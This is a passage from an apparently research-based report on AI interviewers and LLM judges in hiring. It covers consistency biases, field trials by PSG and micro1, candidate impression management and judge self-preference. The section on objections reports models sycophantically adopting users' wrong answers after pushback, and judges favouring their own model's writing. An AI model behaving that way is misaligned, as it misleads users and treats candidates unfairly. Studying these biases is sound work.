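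Training can reduce choice-supportive bias. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), Zhuang, Wang and colleagues trained four models on 2,500 examples, some of which had the model assess the same trait in both a chosen and a rejected option. The bias in interpreting neutral traits fell by more than 90%.

A second run of the same model is not an independent judge, even when the earlier verdict is hidden. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with the answers they gave after reasoning step by step. When the immediate answer was wrong, the full reasoning often ended in the same mistake. A model that misreads a candidate's transcript once may misread it again because of what it learned in training.

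### How one answer affects a different question

A judge filling in a rubric can usually see its earlier scores when it writes the next one. A low score for communication could therefore affect the score for reliability, even if no one recorded a provisional verdict during the interview.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) used 22 open-weight models to test a simple case of a model seeing its own earlier verdict. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of four groups of subjects: activities, foods, animals and social groups. Two of the questions were whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as if it were the model's own answer to one question, then measured its answer to another question about the same subject.

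The measure uses log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Armstrong defines the *coupling* of two questions as

coupling = log-odds of a second yes after a first yes − log-odds of a second yes after a first no

If the model says yes to the second question with probability 70% after answering yes to the first and 50% after answering no, the coupling is the difference in log-odds, 0.85 − 0 = 0.85. A positive coupling means that giving an answer to the first question makes the same answer to the second more likely, and a negative coupling means it makes the same answer less likely. Log-odds can exaggerate the practical effect, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as a shift of 2.3 but hardly ever changes the answer. In probabilities, the average shift was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and 71 points in the remaining model, which was very small.

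Armstrong then looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. The position after "Yes" differs from the position after "No", and this difference has a direction. The differences had a large component in common across topics, so Armstrong could average them into one shared direction for each model. The model seems to keep a general record of having said yes or no, whatever the question was about.

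To remove the mark, Armstrong fixed the model's position along that direction at a typical value in several of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% of it in the 19 models trained to follow instructions.

This is not yet a practical remedy. It requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack. It can also change answers that don't depend on an earlier one. Even the least damaging version caused three of the 19 models to reverse more than a fifth of their answers to questions asked in isolation.

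The effect often ran the opposite way. In 15 of the 22 models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling. Some of this makes sense, since a model that has called chess a sport should be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the model was instructed to answer as a survey respondent, and 81% when it was instructed to be a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their meaning cannot explain the reversal. So an auditor cannot assume that one harsh score always lowers the rest.

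In the main instructions, Armstrong also asked the model to play a randomly selected adult, and a real adult's answers should be somewhat consistent. The questions were short, covered familiar subjects, and came with answers the researcher had inserted. None involved assessing a person from an interview, so the shift could be much larger or smaller in that task.

### Giving way to an objection

A model that clings to its verdict when nobody objects can still give it up too easily when somebody does. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with the changes that probability theory requires. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

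(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. That would lower confidence from 80% to about 61% in this example. Agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. After the researchers allowed for the confidence Gemma gained from seeing its first answer, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect.

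Together, the two biases could lead an interviewer to treat candidates unequally. If it wrongly tells two candidates that their answers were weak, it may raise the rating of the one who objects but not the rating of the one who says nothing.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested how eight current models respond to objections. Each model answered a question, and a scripted user then pushed a different answer three times. When the question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the end, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

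| Question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzle in which one clue disproves the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Puzzle in which disproof needs at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they could not reliably solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could, so most of these concessions came from models that had no sound answer to defend. When Yang and colleagues set reasoning to the maximum in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle. On personal choices, reasoning reduced Sonnet's concession rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left Luna's at about 90%.

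A rating of a candidate's leadership falls between a hard puzzle and a personal choice. The judge can check it against the transcript but can't prove by calculation that it should be 3 rather than 4. More reasoning would probably help when a candidate disputes what they said, but less reliably when they dispute how good it was. Yang and colleagues' models were also answering a user who wanted their opinion, so an interviewer with a rubric and firm instructions may back down less often.

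The quality of the argument made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% began right after the first push. A candidate might therefore gain just by objecting once, which would favour confident people.

A judge should still change its rating when an objection contains new information. If a candidate explains that they were also doing the job of a colleague on leave, the original answer may deserve a higher score, but merely repeating that the answer was good gives the judge no new reason to raise it.

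A judge that has withheld a rating may be especially easy to sway. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less reliable at diagnosis when they were shown the possible answers over several turns, and that they lost more reliability when they had to defend a decision not to answer. A judge that uses Alsayed's option to mark the evidence as insufficient could therefore end up giving an unsupported rating if the candidate keeps talking.

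### Holding candidates to their own words

Candidates can feel the same pressure to be consistent. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched moving dots, chose between two options for their direction, and then estimated the direction more exactly. The earlier choice strongly biased their estimates. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves people the effort of keeping every possibility in mind.

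An AI interviewer can add to this pressure because it can quote the candidate's exact words. Suppose a nervous applicant says "I ran the budget" but only kept track of the spending. The interviewer then asks, "You said you ran the budget. How did you decide what to cut?" The applicant can correct the slip and seem to have been caught exaggerating, or describe a decision that somebody else made. If they describe the decision, a judge reading the transcript may take the second answer as confirmation of the first. Speech recognition errors can also lead the interviewer to quote something the applicant never said.

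Asking "What was your part in the budget?" would let the applicant correct the slip easily. When two statements conflict, quoting them is fairer because the applicant can explain only a conflict they know about. The interviewer could quote both and ask what happened, without assuming that either is true.

### The closest tests

No published experiment seems to test these effects directly in an interview. In a direct test, a model would question people and record provisional scores, and researchers would compare the final scores it gives with and without seeing those records. Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI interviewer holds candidates to a slip by quoting it.

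In the closest test, *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the facts of medical cases a few at a time. In one version, the models saw the diagnostic question at the start and could answer early and revise later. In the other, they saw the question only after all the facts. The table shows accuracy on the largest set (600 cases) for five models that nearly always gave an answer.

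| Model | First answer, when free to answer early | Final answer, when free to answer early | Answer given only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

The two Med42 models, which are specialised for medicine, did much worse when they were free to answer early. The other three corrected most of their early mistakes and did about as well either way. So an early verdict does not necessarily ruin a capable model's final one, at least when later facts point clearly to a single diagnosis. The comparison does not isolate self-consistency pressure, because the two versions also differed in when the models saw the question and the possible answers.

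The models in that test received every fact regardless of their answers, but a model that asks its own questions may never receive the facts that would correct it. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 questioned simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It identified the condition behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other one. In a related test, a separate classifier identified the full set of conditions less often from evidence GPT-5.6 had gathered than from evidence gathered by a program that always asked the most informative question.

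## Two job-interview trials: people judge in one, the AI rates in the other

Experiments on model behaviour can isolate one bias at a time, but they don't show how AI interviewers affect real hiring. Two research teams have studied this with real job applicants. In one trial, human recruiters judged every interview, whether a person or an AI had asked the questions. In the other, the AI rated the applicants it had questioned, and recruiters used its ratings to decide who advanced.

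### A telephone interviewer with human judges

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a trial with PSG Global Solutions, which uses an AI telephone interviewer called Anna. PSG was recruiting customer service staff in the Philippines for jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 applications: 40,103 to Anna, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked Anna.

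Anna and the recruiters followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and let them tailor their follow-up questions. Applicants who finished the interview took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

Jabarian and Henkel's preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), lists one planned difference between the groups: who conducts the interview. In practice, the groups also differed in whether the interviewer judged the applicant. Recruiters judged the applicants they interviewed, but when the AI, Anna, conducted the interview, PSG's scheduling software passed it to a recruiter who had not taken part.

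The table shows what happened to all the applications in the two main groups.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, Anna's interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance, and the probability is very low for each. They already take into account the 5% or so of AI interviews that ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and the 7% that ended because the system broke down.

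The AI interviews' whole advantage in retention arose before the first day of work, because recruiters made more offers after them and a larger share of the people who accepted an offer turned up (73% compared with 69%). Among people who started work, 82% in both groups were still there a month later (626 of 763 after a human interview and 2,172 of 2,653 after an AI interview).

In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian attributes the results to "improved signal extraction", meaning that the AI interviews gave recruiters better information about the applicants. The equal retention rates are compatible with this. If the recruiters had instead become more lenient, the extra hires would probably have been a worse fit, and some would have left within the month. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But one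 month is short, and whether someone starts a job also depends on medical checks, paperwork and competing offers.

### What changed in the conversations

Jabarian and Henkel used an LLM to sort 34,109 transcripts by type and to count the topics in each. Anna covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, and the recruiters covered 5.5. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Jabarian says in a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), that Anna is good at returning to unanswered questions.

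Part of the gap has a simpler cause. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the job, while Anna ended only about 7% this way. A recruiter who will also make the decision can stop asking once the answer seems clear. This saves everyone time if the requirement is firm. But if the recruiter has misunderstood an answer, stopping prevents a later answer from correcting the mistake, and the premature judgement becomes an evidence error. The trial does not show how many of the early endings were mistakes.

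The recruiter's opinion of an applicant may also partly determine how many topics they cover. In the human interviews, applicants who covered more topics received more offers, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other differences. Recruiters presumably go through the whole guide with applicants they like. If so, covering more topics with everyone would help less than the raw link suggests.

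Applicants also spoke differently with Anna than with human recruiters. In the human interviews, offers were more common when there were more exchanges and the applicant used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. Offers were less common when the applicant asked many questions or often made sounds of agreement such as "mm". Anna's interviews had more exchanges and fewer of these questions and sounds, although Jabarian says in the podcast that human recruiters drew out a richer vocabulary.

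It is hard to say how much of this is better evidence. Applicants have little reason to murmur agreement to a machine, so a recruiter who dislikes the habit may prefer the AI interview even if it contains the same facts. Applicants who ask fewer questions can also learn less about the job.

### Judging an interview that someone else conducted

Recruiters scored interviews from 1 to 3. Jabarian and Henkel analysed mainly the scores from PSG's walk-in centres, because recruiters who worked remotely did not have to record them. Anna's interviews averaged 2.01 and those the recruiters conducted themselves averaged 1.90. Anna's applicants received more 2s and fewer 1s, but about as many 3s. The recruiters' written comments were also negative less often for Anna's interviews (28%) than for their own (38%).

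Random assignment makes it unlikely that Anna had better applicants. Those who reached the English test after an AI interview did slightly worse on it, averaging 3.15 out of 6 compared with 3.24 after a human interview. So either Anna drew out better answers, or recruiters were harsher towards people they had questioned themselves. The second possibility would be a role conflict in the human interviews. Similarly, in Kassin and colleagues' mock interrogations, interrogators who expected guilt asked more pressing questions and then judged suspects more harshly.

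The trial cannot separate these explanations, because it had no group in which one recruiter interviewed applicants and another judged them. The setting also differed, since recruiters at the walk-in centres met applicants face to face while Anna spoke to them by phone, so recruiters who judged Anna's interviews worked from a recording.

Recruiters knew whether Anna or a person had asked the questions. In a survey after the trial, 61% of PSG's recruiters predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% predicted more offers. If this scepticism affected their scoring, it probably lowered the scores of applicants Anna interviewed. But recruiters could also have raised those scores to make allowances for applicants who had to deal with a machine.

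Recruiters relied less on the interview when Anna, the AI interviewer, had conducted it. Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants with similar test results and backgrounds, measuring scores in standard deviations, a standard measure of how much scores vary. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10.0-percentage-point higher chance of an offer. When Anna had conducted it, the increase was 7.1 points. The corresponding increase for the English test appeared to be larger with Anna, at 13.7 points rather than 11.5, though that difference is less certain.

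Recruiters may have good reason to trust their own interviews more, because they noticed things that a recording leaves out. But they may also be attached to an impression they formed while asking the questions. The shift was concentrated among recruiters who said interviews mattered more than tests, which fits both explanations. Such attachment would be a reason to welcome the lower weight that a separate judge gives the interview. But the lower weight could also mean that recruiters ignore part of the better interview their employer paid for.

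Separating the roles also took time. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days with Anna and 2.58 days with a recruiter. Anna reached applicants only a few hours sooner at the median, so the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. A recruiter who has conducted an interview can decide almost at once, but someone who didn't conduct it has to find time to go through the recording. PSG had assigned three times as many applications to Anna as to recruiters, so some of the delay may have been a queue of interviews waiting for review.

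PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist and a five-year extension of the research partnership.

### An interviewer that also rates

The AI interviewer from the recruitment platform micro1 both questions applicants and rates them. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested it in two experiments with applicants for junior technical jobs. Two of the paper's four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, work for micro1.

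The employer describes the job, and the system turns the description into a list of skills with criteria for each level. It then holds a video interview of 30 to 40 minutes, choosing, rewording and reordering its questions as it goes. Technical interviews include a short coding task. Immediately after the interview, the system rates the candidate's level in each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior".

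Recruiters receive this report with the video recording and the transcript, and choose the finalists. A hiring manager then interviews the finalists and decides who passes. The manager normally does not see the AI's report, so its ratings should not directly influence that decision.

In the first experiment, more than 1,000 applicants for four kinds of job all completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw the AI's report for one randomly chosen group and relied on conventional résumé screening for the other. Among the 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen by résumé screening. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the data are compatible with a true difference of about 1 to 34 points.

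The second experiment tested the whole process on about 34,500 applicants for one junior developer job. One group went through résumé screening, and the other received an invitation to the AI interview. Each group produced 35 finalists; 12 passed in the résumé group and 19 in the AI group. The 20-percentage-point difference is again large, but it represents only seven people. With a standard error of 11.8 points, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 43-point gain.

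Together, the experiments make a real benefit fairly likely. A simple weighted average of the two differences is about 18 points, with a standard error of 7, although the experiments tested slightly different things. Only the recruiter's information differed in the first, but in the second the AI could also reject applicants. To pass, applicants needed at least a "Mid-level" rating in all three required skills, among other things. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 6,400 who finished the interview met the conditions, and recruiters chose the finalists from that group.

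### What the pass rates measure

Factors other than how well the AI judges may have contributed to the second experiment's result. The AI group was nearly three times as large as the résumé group, and the best 35 people in a larger group will usually be better than the best 35 in a smaller one. Aka and colleagues estimated in simulations that this could explain between 0 and 4.5 of the 20 points, depending on their assumptions.

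A harder problem is that the AI group's finalists may have been more motivated. They had already sat through a long interview for the job, while the résumé group's finalists had only applied. Aka and colleagues counted finalists who missed the manager's interview as not passing, so motivation alone could have raised the AI group's pass rate. The first experiment avoids this problem because both groups had completed the AI interview, so it is the better evidence that the AI's ratings contain information a résumé lacks.

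Records from 4,372 earlier micro1 candidates support the same conclusion. Aka and colleagues trained software to predict the hiring manager's verdict, first from résumé scores and background details and then with the AI's ratings added. They measured how often the software scored a randomly chosen candidate who passed higher than one who failed, where guessing would be right half the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs. The gain was smaller for other jobs, from 78% to 86%, probably because experienced people's résumés are already informative. A few managers may have heard about the AI's ratings from a recruiter, which would make the ratings look more predictive than they are.

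All this evidence checks one interview against another. The hiring manager also asks the questions and judges the answers, so the manager's interview may have the same role conflict. Someone who is merely good at interviews would impress both the AI and the manager. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how well the people hired did their jobs.

Five months after the second experiment, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had found a new job elsewhere, an outcome that no interviewer at micro1 controlled. About 23% of those who passed the AI interview had found one, compared with 21% of those who finished it but failed and 16% of those who never completed it. An earlier version of the paper describes the gap between passing and failing as small and statistically insignificant. Finishing the interview seems to have predicted finding a job better than passing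 it did.

Getting a new job on LinkedIn is a crude measure of skill, since it also depends on how hard someone is looking. Still, the LinkedIn data are a reason not to treat the pass rates as proof that the AI can tell good developers from bad ones.

### Three quarters did not finish

About 25% of the people invited to micro1's AI interview in the second experiment completed it. Age, experience, education and the other recorded characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Applicants the AI would probably have passed were about as likely to drop out as similar applicants it would have failed. Aka and colleagues therefore found little sign that the interview drove away the strongest candidates, though some may have left for reasons a résumé does not show. The prospect of AI assessment can also change how the remaining candidates behave.

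Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut the recruiters' and managers' work from about 160 hours to 82, while the applicants who stayed spent about 4,170 unpaid hours being interviewed. That is roughly 53 hours of applicants' time for each hour the company saved.

The dropouts matter to role conflict because an AI that both interviews and rates applicants can only rate those who finish. The other three quarters get no rating, and the process treats them much like applicants who failed. To find out whether the system overlooks good applicants, a recruiter would have to interview some of the people who left.

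### What the expert check covers

An outside developer read transcripts from the second experiment and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's ratings. Agreement was 100% for React (a tool for building web pages), 95% for HTML and CSS, and 93% for JavaScript. The developer and the AI disagreed on at least one skill for six of the 60 candidates.

However, the check was easier than the AI's task. The developer recorded only whether a candidate had shown a skill, so Aka and colleagues reduced the AI's four levels to two before comparing its ratings with the developer's. Applicants needed a "Mid-level" rating to pass, so confusing "Junior" with "Mid-level" could decide someone's application without counting as a disagreement.

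It also tested only the ratings, not the questions, so it can't show why 21% of candidates were rated "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed. For 7.5%, the AI gave that rating to all three required skills, and bad questions are unlikely to explain most of these cases. But unlike the system that Alsayed tested, micro1's has no label for insufficient evidence, so a candidate who got no proper chance to show a skill can get the same label as one who lacks it.

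In the earlier version of the paper, human raters and an LLM assessed 575 AI interviews and 575 interviews that people had conducted for similar jobs. They rated the AI's technical questions half a standard deviation higher and the flow of its conversations two standard deviations higher. This suggests that micro1's AI asks good questions on the whole, though a question that looks good to a reader may still be wrong for a particular candidate.

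### The comparison that neither trial makes

The table sets out who did what before the hiring decision or the manager's final interview.

| Process | Who asks | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| PSG, human interview | A recruiter | The same recruiter |
| PSG, AI interview | The AI | A recruiter who did not ask |
| micro1, AI interview | The AI | The same AI, then a recruiter who reads its ratings |
| micro1, résumé screening | Nobody | A recruiter who reads the application |

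PSG's results are good evidence that an AI can question people well when somebody else judges them. They do not show that splitting the roles caused the improvement, since Anna also covered more topics and spoke to applicants differently. They also do not show what would have happened if Anna had made the decisions. Anna kept asking questions at points where recruiters often stopped, and an AI that had to reach a verdict might stop early too.

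The micro1 experiments show that an AI's ratings can be useful even when the same system asked the questions. But the experiments compared those ratings with résumé screening, and a résumé provides much less information than a 40-minute interview. An AI could lose a third of its accuracy by clinging to its early impressions and still comfortably beat résumé screening, so the results don't rule out a serious role conflict.

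Neither trial can supply the comparison group that the other lacks. PSG measured offers and retention among call-centre applicants, while micro1 measured how a few dozen finalists for technical jobs did in another interview. Their differences of 1 percentage point and nearly 20 are therefore no evidence about whether it is better to split or combine the roles. A direct test would have the same AI question every applicant and vary only whether the judge had also asked the questions.

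There is little evidence to support removing the remaining people from the process to save still more time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that established that an AI could safely make the final employment decision. In both trials a person still made that decision, and at micro1 that person also asked the finalists new questions.

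## Candidates who adapt to the judge

Candidates try to work out what an interviewer wants, and an AI that both questions and judges them makes this easier. Each follow-up question gives them a hint about what the judge still needs to hear, which they can supply before it settles on a score.

In an invented example, an AI interviewer asks an applicant for a project management job about a project that ran late. The applicant says that moving a clinic to a new booking system took two extra weeks because a supplier missed a deadline. The interviewer asks, "Did you keep the clinic's staff informed about the delay?" The applicant says yes, they sent a message every Friday. The interviewer then asks whether the applicant has done anything to avoid another delay, and the applicant says they now line up a backup supplier for every project.

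The applicant can infer that the rubric probably covers communication and learning from mistakes, and the transcript now contains a good answer on both. The answers may be true, since people leave things out when they tell a story. But a strategic candidate who had done neither could have given the same answers. That candidate will probably also bring up both topics unprompted in the next answer, and the judge may mistake this for ability.

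Stuart and colleagues' AI interviewers seemed to draw out more information when they had the rubric, but an interviewer that knows the rubric can also reveal it through hints. Giving the transcript to a separate judge does not fix this, because the hints have already changed the answers. If a combined system voices its doubts, the candidate can also argue with them, and LLMs sometimes change their judgments in response to objections that contain nothing new.

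### What a prompted answer is worth

A judge can learn something from a prompted answer, but less than from the same claim made spontaneously. Suppose that half of all applicants in this situation kept the staff informed. Of those who did, 60% say so unprompted, and of those who did not, 5% claim unprompted that they did. The interviewer asks the remaining applicants directly, and 95% of those who kept the staff informed say yes, as do 40% of those who did not. The interviewer then asks those who said yes what the staff were worried about. Convincing details come from 80% of those who were telling the truth and 15% of those who were not.

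| What the judge has heard | Chance that the applicant did it |
|---|---|
| The applicant mentioned it unprompted | 92% |
| The applicant did not mention it, and nobody asked | 30% |
| The applicant said yes when asked directly | 50% |
| The applicant said yes and gave convincing details | 84% |

With these invented figures, a judge that gives full credit for the yes is far too generous, but one that ignores prompted answers is unfair to the 40% of truthful applicants who forgot to mention what they did. The second follow-up recovers most of the information lost in the first because it asks for details, which are harder to make up. An AI system or a well-prepared liar could make those up too, which would lower the last figure.

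### Honest and dishonest ways to adapt

Psychologists call attempts to influence a judge's opinion *impression management*. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* counts emphasising real skills and truthfully explaining a past failure as honest forms. The dishonest forms include hiding damaging facts and exaggerating or inventing skills.

The applicant in the example could adapt in four ways. *Honest clarification* adds a true, relevant fact that the first answer left out, such as the Friday messages. *Self-promotion* presents true facts favourably, perhaps by dwelling on the messages and saying little about the delay. A *coached answer* follows a script the applicant has practised, whether or not the story is true. In a *fabrication*, the applicant invents the messages.

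A good design should reward honest clarification, because it corrects an error in the evidence. Self-promotion does little harm if the judge scores the facts and ignores the flattering presentation. Coaching is harder to deal with, because practice may help a nervous person tell a true story clearly but can also produce a false one. *Shake and Fake* quotes a questionnaire item on whether people told "fictional stories prepared in advance of the interview".

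Judges often cannot tell honest impression management from deceptive impression management. *Once an Impression Manager, Always an Impression Manager?* cites research in which trained coders generally failed to do so. But deception does not always help candidates. In a field study reported in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, people who admitted to more faking were not significantly more successful in their interviews, and two earlier field studies had mostly similar results. These findings are somewhat reassuring, although people may not admit to their most successful lies.

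### Guessing what an AI values

Candidates who know that an AI will judge them start adapting before the first question. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human. They apparently do so because they expect an AI to value analysis.

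In one of the studies, 278 people applied to plan an event through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 4.41 on a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment in this study, but they found the same pattern in controlled experiments.

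In one experiment, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. At least four days later, they rated themselves again, some with a different assessor. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure probably overstates the AI's effect, because many people scored close to 6 and ordinary variation between two sittings would have moved some of them above or below the cutoff.

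Goergen and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing what people believed about the AI. Participants ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and the best performers could join a research pool. Each person's score was the sum of the four analytical ranks, from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical). The median was 20 with a human assessor and 19 with an AI. A third group first had to write down a reason the AI might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Their median was 21, so they presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human.

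These shifts are small, and nobody in the experiments answered follow-up questions. But if a short writing task about the judge can change how people describe themselves, a follow-up question that reveals what the judge wants from the candidate probably can too. The candidate would then be adapting to real information, whereas Goergen and colleagues' participants were guessing.

Having a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. When participants learned that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would decide, their median fell between the medians for an AI assessor and a human assessor.

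### Embellishing for an AI

Candidates can present themselves as analytical without lying, but some do use deception. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, reports eight studies of how people respond to AI evaluation. People who expected an AI to evaluate their interview felt more stress and used more deceptive impression management than people who expected a human. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, candidates in these one-way interviews recorded answers to set questions, and participants defended embellishment as necessary in an unpredictable situation.

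The AI scored people who exaggerated their qualifications as highly as people who had those qualifications and described them honestly. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down. But when the evaluators could also see the AI's scores, they relied on those and discounted their own judgement. Adding a human reviewer therefore helps less if the reviewer sees the AI's score first.

How much this should count against AI judges depends on whether faking raises an AI's scores more than a human's. Alsayed cites *Can interviewees fake out AI?* (2025), in which Hickman and colleagues compare faking in self-reports, human interview ratings and AI interview ratings. AI also does not always encourage deception. Goergen and colleagues cite interview research by Suen and Hung in which faking rose or fell depending on the AI's interface and on how humans and AI shared the work.

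In Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments, candidates embellished less when they were told more about how the AI would judge them. The researchers told one group that the AI would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and certain keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. This group embellished about as little as people who expected a human evaluator.

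This result may not answer the objection to follow-ups that reveal the criteria, because the researchers gave everyone in the group the same general description in advance. That description may reduce anxiety, but a candidate who gets a follow-up learns mid-interview which specific fact is missing from their answer, and a dishonest candidate can then invent it.

### Confident wording

A candidate can also gain by changing only the wording of an answer. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested this with 100 interview questions, mostly suited to software jobs. Each question had a confident answer and a hedged version that kept the same content but added phrases such as "I think" or "it seems". Seven LLMs scored simulated ten-question interviews on a five-point scale.

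Confident answers scored 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the confident version higher. Kharchenko and colleagues report that hedging lowered scores by 25.6%, but these averages give a drop of about 20%. The models' praise for the same content also differed. One Llama model praised the clarity of the answers 8 times in 11 confident interviews and never in 11 hedged ones. The models were small even for 2025, so the size of the penalty may be different in current models.

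Candidates who are sure of an answer can drop "I think" without being dishonest, so anyone who knows to do this gains an easy advantage. People who hedge out of habit or politeness lose out. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study in which women hedged slightly more than men in job interviews (22.1 versus 20.3 hedges per 1,000 words).

Sometimes a hedge is informative. An engineer who says "I think the database caused the outage" may mean that nobody confirmed it, and a judge that rewards certainty would rate a confidently wrong colleague higher. A questioner can help the judge by asking how the engineer knows. The judge could then tell whether the engineer was unsure or only being polite, which it cannot tell from the first reply alone.

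Alsayed tried a different remedy by checking whether an LLM reached the same decision on three wordings of the same answer. In an early trial, the LLM advanced one version of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected the other two. The system therefore deferred its decision whenever equivalent wordings led to different results. In the main test, this blocked 11 more decisions, but 10 of them had matched the reference judgement, so the check mostly held back decisions that were probably sound.

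### Text written by the judge's own model

An applicant can also have an LLM do the writing, and the choice of LLM may affect the score. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. When the LLMs then compared résumés, most strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

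Much of this may be a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o and a Llama model showed no consistent preference for their own text over another LLM's. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and assumed that every applicant uses one. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those LLMs scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges had only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's were the most favoured, averaging 0.45 points above the judges' usual score. The least favoured were by a small Llama model that people can run free on a laptop, and they averaged 0.53 points below it.

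The advantage was much smaller when the judges also had the candidate's CV, with the largest average gain falling to 0.12 points. Preference for a model's own letters then ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the worst pairing of writers, the mismatch alone put about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the pattern to features such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, so the judges seem to be rewarding a style rather than detecting hidden signs of which model wrote the letter.

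Both studies concern written applications, but a similar bias could enter an interview if a candidate reads out answers that the judge's own model wrote. The drop from 0.45 to 0.12 suggests that style matters less once the judge has other evidence, which a good follow-up question could provide.

### Help during the interview

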